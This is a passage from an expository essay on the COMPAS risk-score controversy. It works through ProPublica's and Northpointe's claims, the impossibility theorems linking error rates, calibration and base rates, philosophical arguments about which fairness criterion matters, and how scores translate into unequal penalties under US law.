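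Lowenkamp worked in the probation and pretrial services office of the Administrative Office of the United States Courts. The federal courts have their own risk tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, and Lowenkamp had co-written a study that found no racial bias in it. ProPublica's article had cast doubt on such tools in general, so Lowenkamp had a stake in the dispute. Flores worked at a California state university and Bechtel at a criminal justice institute. The three said they did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing, and acknowledged that their article had not gone through blind peer review. Their data are public and Hamilton's rerun produced similar results, so the result does not depend much on trusting them.

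They object that ProPublica tested the recidivism scales on pretrial defendants, although Northpointe built the scales for people under supervision after conviction. They argue that this alone discredits the study, but their own regression uses the same defendants. Broward County did give judges these scores before trial, so the objection is a better criticism of the county's use of the scores than of ProPublica's study.

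### ProPublica's technical response

ProPublica answered Northpointe's methodological criticisms one at a time. Several were minor, and its answers mostly dispose of them.

| Northpointe's criticism | ProPublica's answer |
|---|---|
| Different samples gave different results. | True, but the two-year analysis needed a full two years of records, and the time-based analysis did not. |
| It treated the concordance index, a measure of ranking, as percentage accuracy. | It never used the words "percent accuracy", and Northpointe's own 2008 study called the index a measure of predictive accuracy. |
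| It ignored the choice of norm group, which affects the scores. | It used the labels that Northpointe's software actually gave each defendant. |
| It was unclear whether the people were awaiting trial when scored. | The county's data record each person's legal status at scoring. |

ProPublica also conceded a small error in the time intervals of its survival analysis, which it said did not change the results.

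ProPublica's answer on base rates is much weaker. It said it had accounted for them through its regression and through likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of the higher-risk label was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and from this ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own tables show the opposite, by a small margin. The label raises the odds of rearrest by a larger factor for white defendants, but their odds are lower to begin with. For Black defendants, odds of 1.06 multiplied by 1.61 give 1.70, or a 63% chance of rearrest. For white defendants, odds of 0.65 multiplied by 2.23 give 1.45, or 59%.

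Northpointe had also accused ProPublica of presenting Model Errors as if they were Target Population Errors. ProPublica denied it, and its original tables do keep the two separate. In its general reply to the company, however, ProPublica made this mistake when it wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, against 23% of comparable white defendants. Those figures are the shares of black and white defendants without a rearrest who had been labelled higher risk. Among all defendants labelled higher risk, the label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

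Northpointe also reasonably objected that comparing true and false positive rates at this cutoff is inconclusive. The higher-risk label caught 72% of Black defendants who were rearrested and 52% of white defendants who were, but it also wrongly flagged a larger share of Black defendants who were not. Because both rates were higher for Black defendants, the test was not simply worse for either group. ProPublica replied that these comparisons did not help answer its question of whether higher scores were distributed unequally. That question is narrower than whether the software was biased, which ProPublica had answered in its headline.

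The two sides also disagreed about the regression behind "45 percent more likely". Northpointe called it misspecified, and Flores and colleagues found it odd to predict a score from a rearrest that came later. ProPublica said it was looking for a link between race and higher scores, not trying to predict reoffending. The regression is legitimate as a description of who received which scores. ProPublica added that, after adjustment for age, sex and prior crimes, Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. But the supporting model compares high scorers with low scorers of the same race, and Black defendants with low scores had a higher rearrest rate than white defendants with low scores (35% against 29%). That alone makes the increase in rearrest rate from low to high scorers look smaller for Black defendants, even though the rates among high scorers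 were almost the same, at 75% and 73%.

### Equal meaning and unequal errors

Both sides' strongest claims are true and compatible. Suppose a tool labels people in two groups of 100 as higher or low risk. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled higher risk and 20% of those labelled low risk are rearrested, so each label means the same thing in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
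| **People labelled higher risk** | 70 | 30 |
| **Of these, not rearrested** | 28 | 12 |
| **People labelled low risk** | 30 | 70 |
| **Of these, not rearrested** | 24 | 56 |
| **False positive rate** | 28 ÷ 52 = 54% | 12 ÷ 68 = 18% |
| **False negative rate** | 6 ÷ 48 = 13% | 14 ÷ 32 = 44% |

Predictive parity is perfect in this example, but people in Group A who are not rearrested are three times as likely to have the higher-risk label as such people in Group B. Northpointe therefore cannot use equal predictive values to show that errors affect the two groups equally. ProPublica cannot use unequal error rates to show that the label exaggerates Group A's risk, because the error rates differ here even though the label does not exaggerate that risk. ProPublica's regression has the same limitation because it compares people with the same outcome, and people in Group A get the higher-risk label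 more often whether or not they are rearrested.

The Broward data look much like this example, with small departures from parity. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), which searches for the subgroups a model treats worst, supports the findings of large gaps in error rates that harm Black defendants and good calibration for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues explained that the conflict follows mathematically from different base rates. They thought a score that meant different things by race would be hard to defend, but they did not dismiss the unequal errors as unavoidable. Courts could change the consequences of a higher score, for example by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring. They also warned that, because Northpointe kept its algorithm secret, equal rearrest rates could not rule out every form of bias.

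Hamilton concluded that each side had chosen and stressed measures that suited its position. Hamilton criticized Northpointe more, because the company sells the tool and its report did not acknowledge the conflict of interest. The most telling omission Hamilton identified was that Northpointe described the regression test as the standard way to look for race effects but did not run it. Hamilton also called it contradictory for Northpointe to say that false positive rates ignore base rates and that they rise with base rates. That criticism seems too harsh, because both statements can be true. The formula for the false positive rate contains no base rate, but the rate is higher in Group A because more people there are at high risk.

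Hamilton then calculated several measures that neither side had used. White defendants who were rearrested had an average score of 4.72, only half a point higher than the 4.22 average for Black defendants who were not. Hamilton's test of calibration is less convincing. It compares the share of each group labelled higher risk with the share rearrested. Among Black defendants, 58% were labelled higher risk and 52% were rearrested; among white defendants, the figures were 33% and 39%. ProPublica had made the same comparison in its general reply, as proof that the tool put too many Black defendants in the higher-risk group. But a "higher risk" label does not mean that everyone who has it will reoffend, and the result depends on the cutoff. If only scores of 8 to 10 count as higher risk, the tool flags 27% of Black defendants, which by the same logic would mean it underestimates their risk.

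Much of the confusion came from the word "bias". In August 2016 a data scientist, abegong (2016), posted an analysis of the scores on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica reporters, replied that COMPAS "over predicts" the risk of Black defendants. He cited the 805 Black defendants who were labelled higher risk but were not rearrested. The data scientist asked whether ProPublica meant that the score was statistically biased or unfair in some other way, and Larson told them to take a closer look at the published articles.

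## Why the fairness criteria cannot all hold

The labels had the same meaning for groups A and B in the previous section, but the false positive rates were 54% and 18%. In the autumn of 2016, several researchers independently proved that this conflict arises whenever two groups have different base rates and the tool makes mistakes. Two of the proofs use only school algebra.

### An equation from the two-by-two table

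In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) shows that predictive parity can conflict with "error rate balance", which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Computer scientists call this equalized odds. The proof uses one equation, which follows from the definitions.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number with a rearrest is p × N, and the higher-risk label catches all of them except the false negatives, so the number of true positives is

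TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N

The number without a rearrest is (1 − p) × N, and the label wrongly covers a share FPR of them:

FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N

Positive predictive value is TP ÷ (TP + FP), so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Putting the first two lines into the third and dividing by (1 − p) × N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

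The derivation requires no assumptions about the tool or the people, so the identity holds for any table with at least one true positive, as it does for ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate p** | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| **p/(1 − p)** | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| **(1 − PPV)/PPV** | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| **1 − FNR** | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| **Product, equal to the FPR** | 44.85% | 23.45% |

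If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds of rearrest. In ProPublica's whole file, the predictive value is 0.61 and the false negative rate is 0.374. If both figures applied to each race, the false positive rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would thus produce a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found. The higher false negative rate for white defendants widens the gap, and the slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants narrows it.

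A designer can choose which of the three quantities differs, but one of them must. The table below holds two at a time at their values for the whole file.

| Held equal | Left to differ | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PPV 61%, FNR 37%** | FPR | 42% | 26% |
| **PPV 61%, FPR 32%** | FNR | 52% | 22% |
| **FPR 32%, FNR 37%** | PPV | 67% | 56% |

ProPublica's file overstates both base rates, but the identity works with any base rates, and the conflict remains as long as they differ.

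Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly satisfies predictive parity when the cutoff is a score of 5 or higher, so unequal errors have to appear at all of those cutoffs. At lower cutoffs predictive parity fails, even though the scores are approximately calibrated within groups. This can happen because the people flagged have a range of scores, and the mix of scores can differ between groups. Suppose a medium score means a 50% chance of rearrest and a high score 75%, for everyone. If 40 of 100 flagged people in one group have medium scores and the rest have high scores, 65 of the 100 will be rearrested. If 80 of 100 flagged people in another group have medium scores, 55 will be rearrested. This effect probably explains part of the gap between 63% and 59% in Broward, since flagged Black defendants had more of the highest scores.

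### Adding up the scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, dispensed with the cutoff. They considered tools that give each person a probability and set three conditions:

- Strict calibration within each group, so that a score of 0.6 means a 60% rearrest rate in both.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are not rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
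- Balance for the positive class: people who are rearrested have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

The proof counts the total score in each group in two ways. Suppose a group has N people, of whom μ are rearrested. Fifty people with a score of 0.6 have 30 points between them, and calibration requires that 30 of them be rearrested. The same holds at every score, so the scores of the whole group add up to μ. Now split that total by outcome. If x is the average score of people not rearrested and y the average score of people rearrested, then

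(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Dividing by N and rearranging gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Writing the equation once for each group and subtracting leaves

[p₁/(1 − p₁) − p₂/(1 − p₂)] × (1 − y) = 0

One of the two factors must be zero. If the first is zero, the base rates are equal. If the second is zero, y is 1 and x is 0, so prediction is perfect, with everyone who will be rearrested scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0.

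Groups A and B fit the scheme if the higher-risk label becomes a score of 0.6 and the low-risk label a score of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sum of scores** | 70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.2 = 48 | 30 × 0.6 + 70 × 0.2 = 32 |
| **People rearrested** | 48 | 32 |
| **Average score, rearrested** | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| **Average score, not rearrested** | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The sums match the rearrests, as calibration demands, and both averages are higher in Group A.

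The theorem covers any method of producing scores, including a judge's own estimates, whether or not race is an input. Applying it to COMPAS requires replacing each decile score with the rearrest rate of the people who received it.

Chouldechova's result assumes a cutoff and compares only the people above it, while Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem needs no cutoff but requires every score, including low ones, to be accurate in both groups. The two results therefore have different exceptions. If a label produced no false positives, its predictive value would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups, even if it missed 40% of reoffenders in each. Predictive parity and error-rate balance would then both hold, despite unequal base rates and imperfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem rules this case out, because the low-risk label would be wrong more often in the group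 with the higher base rate. No recidivism tool comes close to having no false positives, so the exception has no practical use.

### Compromises

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: if the three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much room there is. They assume a tool whose scores are correct for the population as a whole and measure two things. Imbalance is how much higher the scores of one group are among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is how much more often that group is rearrested among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums, which count most the outcomes and scores where both groups are well represented. For Black and white defendants the result is

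imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (Black share of people rearrested − Black share of people not rearrested)

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a rearrest counts as 1 and no rearrest as 0. Setting this error to zero, or making the two shares equal, recovers the theorem.

With ProPublica's counts, if each label is scored at its rearrest rate for Black and white defendants together (62% and 32%), the mean squared error is 0.226 and the two shares are 66.3% and 54.7%, so the right-hand side is 0.0263. On the left-hand side, imbalance is 0.0147 and miscalibration is 0.0116. Elzayn and Goldin call the sum a "total unfairness budget", but that name is misleading here because the imbalance works against Black defendants and the miscalibration works in their favour. At a given accuracy, a tool can reduce imbalance or miscalibration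 only by increasing the other.

Full parity in Broward would have meant that, for both races, 62% of flagged defendants and 32% of unflagged defendants reoffended. By the same arithmetic, the tool would have had to flag 65% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants, instead of 59% and 35%. The false positive rates would then have been 51% and 16%. The departures from parity that Hamilton criticised therefore narrowed the gap in false positive rates.

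A more accurate tool reduces the sum, so accuracy and fairness can improve together. When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data, adding features lowered the sum. Standard methods for making models fairer mostly moved the unfairness from one measure to another, and those that lost accuracy tended to raise the sum. They also cite a 2023 study by Andrew Bell and colleagues, who found that several criteria can often hold approximately if small violations are tolerable. At COMPAS's level of accuracy, the violations are not small. In the earlier table of three options, the quantity allowed to differ did so by 11 to 30 percentage points.

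Another compromise keeps calibration and equalises only one kind of error. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this by randomly discarding information. Take two new groups of 100, in which everyone has a calibrated score of 0.9 or 0.1. Group C has 50 people at each score and a base rate of 50%. Group D has 20 people at 0.9 and 80 at 0.1, and a base rate of 26%. People who are not rearrested have an average score of 0.18 in Group C and 0.12 in Group D. To raise Group D's average for these people to 0.18, the designer picks 42% of all its members at random and replaces their scores with 0.26, the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because, on average, 26% of a random selection from Group D will be rearrested.

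The change makes the scores for Group D worse and benefits nobody in Group C. It also widens the gap in average scores among people who were rearrested, because Group D's average falls from 0.65 to 0.49 while Group C's stays at 0.82. Pleiss and colleagues object to their own method because it helps no one and makes individual scores depend on chance. They prove that no other calibrated method could equalise the errors with fewer mistakes.

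The method fails altogether for COMPAS. Suppose each Black defendant's score is the actual rearrest rate of Black defendants with the same label. By ProPublica's counts, those who were not rearrested then have an average score of about 0.48. White defendants cannot match this, because even discarding all information about them would only give each one a score of 0.39, their base rate. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the only worthwhile improvement in such a case is to predict better for the group with the larger errors, by collecting more data or finding better features. In their three experiments, the constraint did little harm only for heart disease, where the two age groups' errors were already nearly equal.

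A court could also leave the scores alone and use a different cutoff for each race. COMPAS ranks Black and white defendants about equally well, so a higher cutoff for Black defendants could bring their error rates close to those of white defendants at a cutoff of 5. In Flores and colleagues' sample, those are a false positive rate of roughly 22% and a false negative rate of roughly 50%. The high-risk label would then be correct for about 71% of the Black defendants who received it and 59% of the white defendants. Two people with the same score could also receive different labels because of their race. The next section covers how such a policy would affect crime and detention.

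Two recent results change the assumptions instead. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) assumes that people adjust their behavior to the consequences of being classified, so base rates are no longer fixed. Error-rate balance and predictive parity can then both hold, but only if the two groups face different rewards or penalties for the same classification. The groups are then treated unequally in the penalty rather than the label, and a court could hardly defend a harsher sentence for one race at the same risk level.

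Both criteria can also hold when the outcome has more than two values. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the tool can detect only whether it lies above or below one half, so it gives a score of 0.25 or 0.75. One group makes up 10% of the people below one half and 90% of those above. Both groups have the same average outcome at each score and the same score at each outcome, so both criteria hold perfectly although the groups differ and the predictions are imprecise. The example depends on each group's share of the population changing abruptly at the point where the tool divides people. The criteria again cannot both hold if a group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average score never changes faster than the outcome itself. Time until rearrest has many possible values, so the theorem does not automatically apply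 to it, though nothing suggests that real data would resemble this example.

### Hellman's case for error ratios

The proofs do not establish which criterion to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues made no recommendation. Philosophers and lawyers have since argued about whether each criterion measures fairness at all. If a criterion does not measure fairness, giving it up involves no loss of fairness.

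Hellman (2020), in the law review article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were measuring different things. Northpointe's measure, predictive parity, concerns what a judge should believe. If a high score means something different for Black and white defendants, a judge does not know how confident to be that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's measure concerns action, because it reflects how the tool treats people who will obey the law. Hellman considers predictive parity a poor measure of fairness because fairness usually concerns how people are treated.

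Hellman therefore proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, rather than requiring equal error rates. This ratio indicates how a tool trades one kind of mistake for the other. In Broward, at a cutoff of 5, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. The tool erred towards caution with Black defendants and towards leniency with white defendants. Hellman considers this difference a reason to suspect unfairness, though not unfairness in itself, because the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice.

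The measure is weak evidence about the tool, because we should expect a calibrated tool to produce unequal ratios when base rates differ. The equation in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof can be rearranged as x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). Here x is the average score of people who are not rearrested, and 1 − y is how far the scores of people who are rearrested fall below 1 on average. These two quantities correspond to the two error rates. For any strictly calibrated tool, their ratio equals the odds of rearrest in the group. In Broward, those odds are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so the ratios differ however good the tool is, and a cutoff can widen the difference. An unequal ratio is still a reason to ask where the base rates come from, which is part of Hellman's point.

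Hellman also argues that better accuracy is the most promising remedy. It would mean fewer errors, but by the same equation it would leave the ratio for average scores unchanged until prediction became perfect. Hellman's practical suggestion, which does not depend on changing that ratio, is that a designer could use race to decide which other facts to count. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, in which case a tool that counted it only for white defendants would make fewer mistakes. Many designers assume that American law forbids using race in this way, but Hellman argues that it often does not.

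### Long's case against equal false positive rates

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and defends calibration. Long starts with a judge who detains people above a certain risk and has to weigh needless detention against crimes by people on release. If a correct decision has a value of zero and releasing someone who reoffends is k times as bad as a needless detention, the judge minimises expected harm by detaining anyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + k). Chouldechova cites estimates of k from 2.6 to more than 15, which give cutoffs from 28% down to about 6%. In Broward, 22% of defendants with the lowest score were rearrested, so a 6% cutoff would mean detaining everyone. Long adds that such a calculation may not be able to account for rights against needless detention.

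The risk cutoff for detention should be the same for two people if the harms at stake are the same. Miscalibration breaks this rule without anyone noticing. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants. A judge who detains everyone at 8 or above then detains Black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants. This is a good answer to Hellman's division between belief and action, since a judge acts on what the score leads them to believe.

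When scores are calibrated and base rates differ, equalising false positive rates requires a lower cutoff for the group with the lower base rate, whatever the people in that group stand to lose. Long accepts different cutoffs when errors do more harm to one group, and thinks errors in pretrial detention may do more harm to Black communities. In that case, the harm justifies the different cutoffs, regardless of the base rates.

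Long's main example is a course with two discussion sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The instructor gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in Section 2, four of them wrongly, so 80% of the Bs are correct in each section. But the false positive rate, the share of papers deserving an A that received a B, is 10% (2 of 20) in Section 1 and 40% (4 of 10) in Section 2. Filbert, who deserved an A and received a B in Section 2, complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get the wrong grade there as in Section 1.

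Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about being in his section. The instructor graded every paper in the same way, so Filbert would have done no better in Section 1 and has no reason to wish he had been in it. Long argues that if a group's higher false positive rate gives its members no reason to prefer being in another group, it also gives them no grounds to complain that the procedure is unfair.

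In this example, A grades are right 90% of the time in Section 1 but only 60% in Section 2, so the grading is calibrated only for Bs. Different numbers would fix this flaw. If both grades were right 80% of the time in both sections, the false positive rates would be about 7% and 47%, and Filbert's complaint would be no stronger.

Long's argument is harder to apply when the groups are races. Filbert's paper would be the same in either class section, but a Black defendant's arrest record might be different if the defendant were white, because race can affect where police patrol, whom they stop and what work a person can find. Such a defendant could reasonably prefer to have been in the other group. Long's argument shows that the instructor, or the tool, treats equal records equally, but it does not show that the records are a fair basis for comparison. Long says that COMPAS may be miscalibrated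 for actual crime if arrests are biased.

Long's second argument uses a hypothetical case in which a high risk score brings a benefit, because a county gives cash to defendants likely to be rearrested. Equal false positive rates would require a higher cutoff for Black defendants, so some of them would receive nothing while white defendants at the same risk were paid. Long suggests that the criterion appeals to people in the COMPAS case because it happens to help the disadvantaged group there. The argument works well against the view that fairness always requires equal false positive rates. Someone who applies the criterion only to harmful errors can accept the example and still apply the criterion to detention.

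Long still gives false positive rates a role. Each additional needless detention may do more harm in a neighbourhood where many harmless people are already in jail, which would be a reason for a higher cutoff there. Unequal rates can also be a sign of miscalibration. A calibrated tool can still be needlessly inaccurate for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints like this, which involve no comparison with other people, from comparative ones. The criteria in the COMPAS dispute test only for comparative unfairness.

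### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that even predictive parity is not required for fairness. He lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature and looks for a perfectly fair prediction that violates them.

Each person in a population receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into Room A or Room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the labelled chance as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could do better.

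By chance, Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The results below assume that the coins land in exactly the expected proportions.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate (heads)** | 50% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 40% |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 40% |
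| **Ratio of the two rates** | 3 | 1 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 75% | 60% |
| **Negative predictive value** | 87.5% | 60% |
| **Average score, heads** | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| **Average score, tails** | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Calibration within groups holds, because a coin labelled 0.6 lands heads 60% of the time in either room. The other ten criteria all fail even though the base rates are equal. They include ProPublica's error rates, Northpointe's predictive values and Hellman's ratio, although Hellman never claimed that fairness requires equal ratios. These failures are consistent with the theorem, because equal base rates make it possible for a tool to satisfy all three conditions but do not guarantee it. The results differ between the rooms because most of Room A's coins are easy to predict, while Room B's are all close to even.

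Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, because a single fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require it. A violation may still be evidence of unfairness, and calibration may not be enough to make a tool fair. An unjust policy can also rely on fair predictions. The remedy may then be to change the policy, for instance by using different cutoffs for bail, or to change the social conditions behind it.

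Calibration itself can have the awkward consequence that a tool must use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in Room A land heads 10% of the time and those in Room B 30%. Only a prediction that uses the room is then calibrated. If the rooms were races, a calibrated tool would have to take race into account, and Hedden would accept that rather than give up calibration.

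The random assignment makes the algorithm look obviously fair, but it also limits what the example shows. Over many random assignments, Room A and Room B would have the same error rates on average, so the gaps in the table are due to chance, unlike a gap between races that recurs from year to year. Hedden grants that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and no influence on how the coins land. The example refutes the claim that fairness between any two groups requires equal error rates, but a critic of COMPAS can still make the narrower claim that equal error rates matter between groups with a history of unequal treatment.

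### Replies to Long and Hedden

The most direct reply to Hedden is a paper by Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and two colleagues, which Hertweck (2023) summarised for a general audience in *People are not coins*. They argue that predictions about people differ morally from predictions about coins and call for different fairness constraints. This objection counts against applying the coin result directly to courts, but it does not show that the error-rate criteria are universal requirements, which is the claim Hedden disputed.

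Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that could support either side, depending on what justifies detention. They consider a decision rule unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If detention is justified by what the defendant will actually do, two people who will not reoffend should face the same chance of detention, as ProPublica's standard requires. If it is justified by the risk that a court can know about at the hearing, two people with the same risk should be treated alike, as Long's standard requires. Courts can know only the risk, which favours Long's standard for individual decisions. A legislature choosing among tools or penalties can look at the outcomes of thousands of past cases, so it has less excuse for ignoring how the errors were distributed.

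Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to remove the conflict by modifying both criteria so that they are always compatible. The theorems still hold for the original criteria. Anyone who adopts the modified ones still has to explain why the original comparison was wrong, including to the 805 Black defendants who were wrongly labelled higher risk.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) challenges the idea that any comparison of rates can settle whether an algorithm is fair. It considers two algorithms, one that predicts crime and one that processes camera footage. Both have different error rates for different racial groups, yet the first seems more objectionable than the second. Equalized odds and calibration cannot explain why. The paper argues that Hellman's idea of compounding injustice cannot either, because unjust social conditions lie behind racial differences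 in crime in both cases. It proposes a counterfactual test instead. Its examples support Hedden's view that unequal error rates do not by themselves make an algorithm unfair. They also pose a problem for defenders of calibration, because a prediction can be equally reliable for both races and still rest on evidence that a court should not use.

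## How scores become unequal penalties

The fairness criteria compare scores and labels, but a defendant is affected by the decision a court makes with them. Some researchers assume a rule that turns scores into penalties and calculate who would receive the heavier penalties. Others study judges who were given real scores and find that the judges often did not follow them.

### Chouldechova's penalty model

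Chouldechova, who derived the equation linking error rates to base rates, also built a simple model of punishment. "Penalty" here includes pretrial outcomes such as higher bail, which the law does not regard as punishment. Under the model's MinMax rule, everyone labelled higher-risk receives the maximum penalty, t_max, and everyone else receives the minimum, t_min.

Consider only the people without a rearrest. In each group, a share equal to the false positive rate receives the maximum and the rest receive the minimum, so the average penalty is

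t_min + (t_max − t_min) × FPR

Subtracting the average for white defendants from the average for Black defendants removes the first term:

gap in average penalty = (t_max − t_min) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

Suppose a higher-risk label in Broward meant ten extra days of detention. The false positive rates were 44.85% for Black defendants and 23.45% for white defendants, a gap of 21.4 percentage points. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants would therefore spend about 2.1 more days in detention on average than white defendants. Within this group, only the 805 Black and 349 white defendants wrongly labelled higher risk would serve extra time, ten days each.

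The same reasoning applies to people who were rearrested, but using the 19.7-point gap in false negative rates. The table gives the average number of extra days, with gaps calculated from unrounded figures.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not rearrested** | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| **Rearrested** | 7.2 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| **Everyone** | 5.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The overall gap is larger than either of the others because a larger share of Black defendants were rearrested, and rearrested defendants have more extra days on average. White defendants who were rearrested would serve less than a day more than Black defendants who were not.

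If the minimum penalty is no jail, the ratio of the false positive rates matters more than the difference. A Black defendant without a rearrest would then be 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as a white defendant without one. Chouldechova points out that this could happen with minor offences, where a court may order a community sanction instead of jail.

Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova found that false positive rates remained higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar numbers of prior offences, and among those facing only misdemeanour charges. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.65 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7.

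A court could also avoid a cutoff and let the penalty rise evenly from the minimum at a score of 1 to the maximum at a score of 10. Chouldechova tried both rules on the Broward defendants, with sentence ranges adapted from Pennsylvania's guidelines. Under both, Black defendants received longer hypothetical sentences on average than white defendants. This held both for defendants who were later rearrested and for those who weren't, except at the most serious charge level, where there were few cases. The results only illustrate the rules and don't forecast real sentences, partly because the data lacked the detail needed to grade each person's criminal record, so Chouldechova treated every defendant as having the same short record.

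A court can change one of the formula's two factors, the penalty, without changing the tool. If the label added two days instead of ten, the gap among people without a rearrest would fall to 0.4 days. Equalising the false positive rates is harder. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the Black rate to the white rate, while keeping the label equally reliable for both groups, would raise the Black false negative rate to around 70%. The label would then apply to about a third of Black defendants with a rearrest and half of white ones, so the two-day gap among people with a rearrest would reverse. Chouldechova therefore suggests that giving up predictive parity may sometimes be better, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

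### Disparate impact in American law

Chouldechova calls the gap in average penalties "disparate impact", meaning an unintended and disproportionate harm to one group. Her measure considers only the unequal effect, while the American legal doctrine of the same name also considers whether the practice causing it is justified. The Supreme Court established the doctrine for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). An employer whose hiring test excludes far more Black than white applicants can be liable without intending to discriminate, unless the employer shows that the test is related to the job. Even then, the applicants can win by identifying a less discriminatory test that would serve the employer as well.

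The disparate impact doctrine has little force in criminal sentencing because it comes from statutes, mainly on employment and housing, that do not govern the sentences judges impose. Federal civil rights law also forbids discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, which can include courts. But since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals have been unable to sue under that law over unintended effects.

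The constitutional guarantee of equal protection is harder to use, because under *Washington v. Davis* (1976) a person who challenges a racially neutral rule must prove a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court applied this requirement to sentencing in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of the state's murder cases. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. The court assumed the study was sound but ruled against him five to four, because he had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. A defendant who objected to the racial gap in COMPAS's false positive rates would face the same obstacle, since such a gap can arise without anyone intending it.

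### One threshold for everyone

Separate cutoffs would close the gap in false positive rates, but at a price. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated that price for pretrial detention. They assume that policymakers want to prevent violent crime by released defendants without detaining more people than necessary. Their objective adds up, over everyone the court detains,

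p − c

where p is the person's probability of committing a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. A value of 0.2 for c means that detaining five people is worth it if doing so prevents one violent crime. Detaining someone with a 30% risk then adds 0.1 to the total, and detaining someone with a 10% risk subtracts 0.1. The total is highest when the court detains everyone whose risk is above c and nobody else. Race does not appear in the expression, so the best threshold is the same for every group.

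Long's judge followed this rule, and Long's exception applies here too. If detention did more harm in one community, the best threshold there would be higher. The objective also counts all violent crimes as equally harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this objective "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term effects.

They then look for the best rule under each of three fairness constraints:

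- Statistical parity: the court detains the same share of each racial group.
- Conditional statistical parity: the court detains the same share of each group among people with a similar number of prior convictions.
- Predictive equality: the false positive rate is the same for each group.

Statistical parity can be met by detaining the same share of each group, such as the riskiest 30%. Because the groups have different spreads of risk, the threshold for detention is different in each. Conditional statistical parity can be met in the same way within each band of prior convictions.

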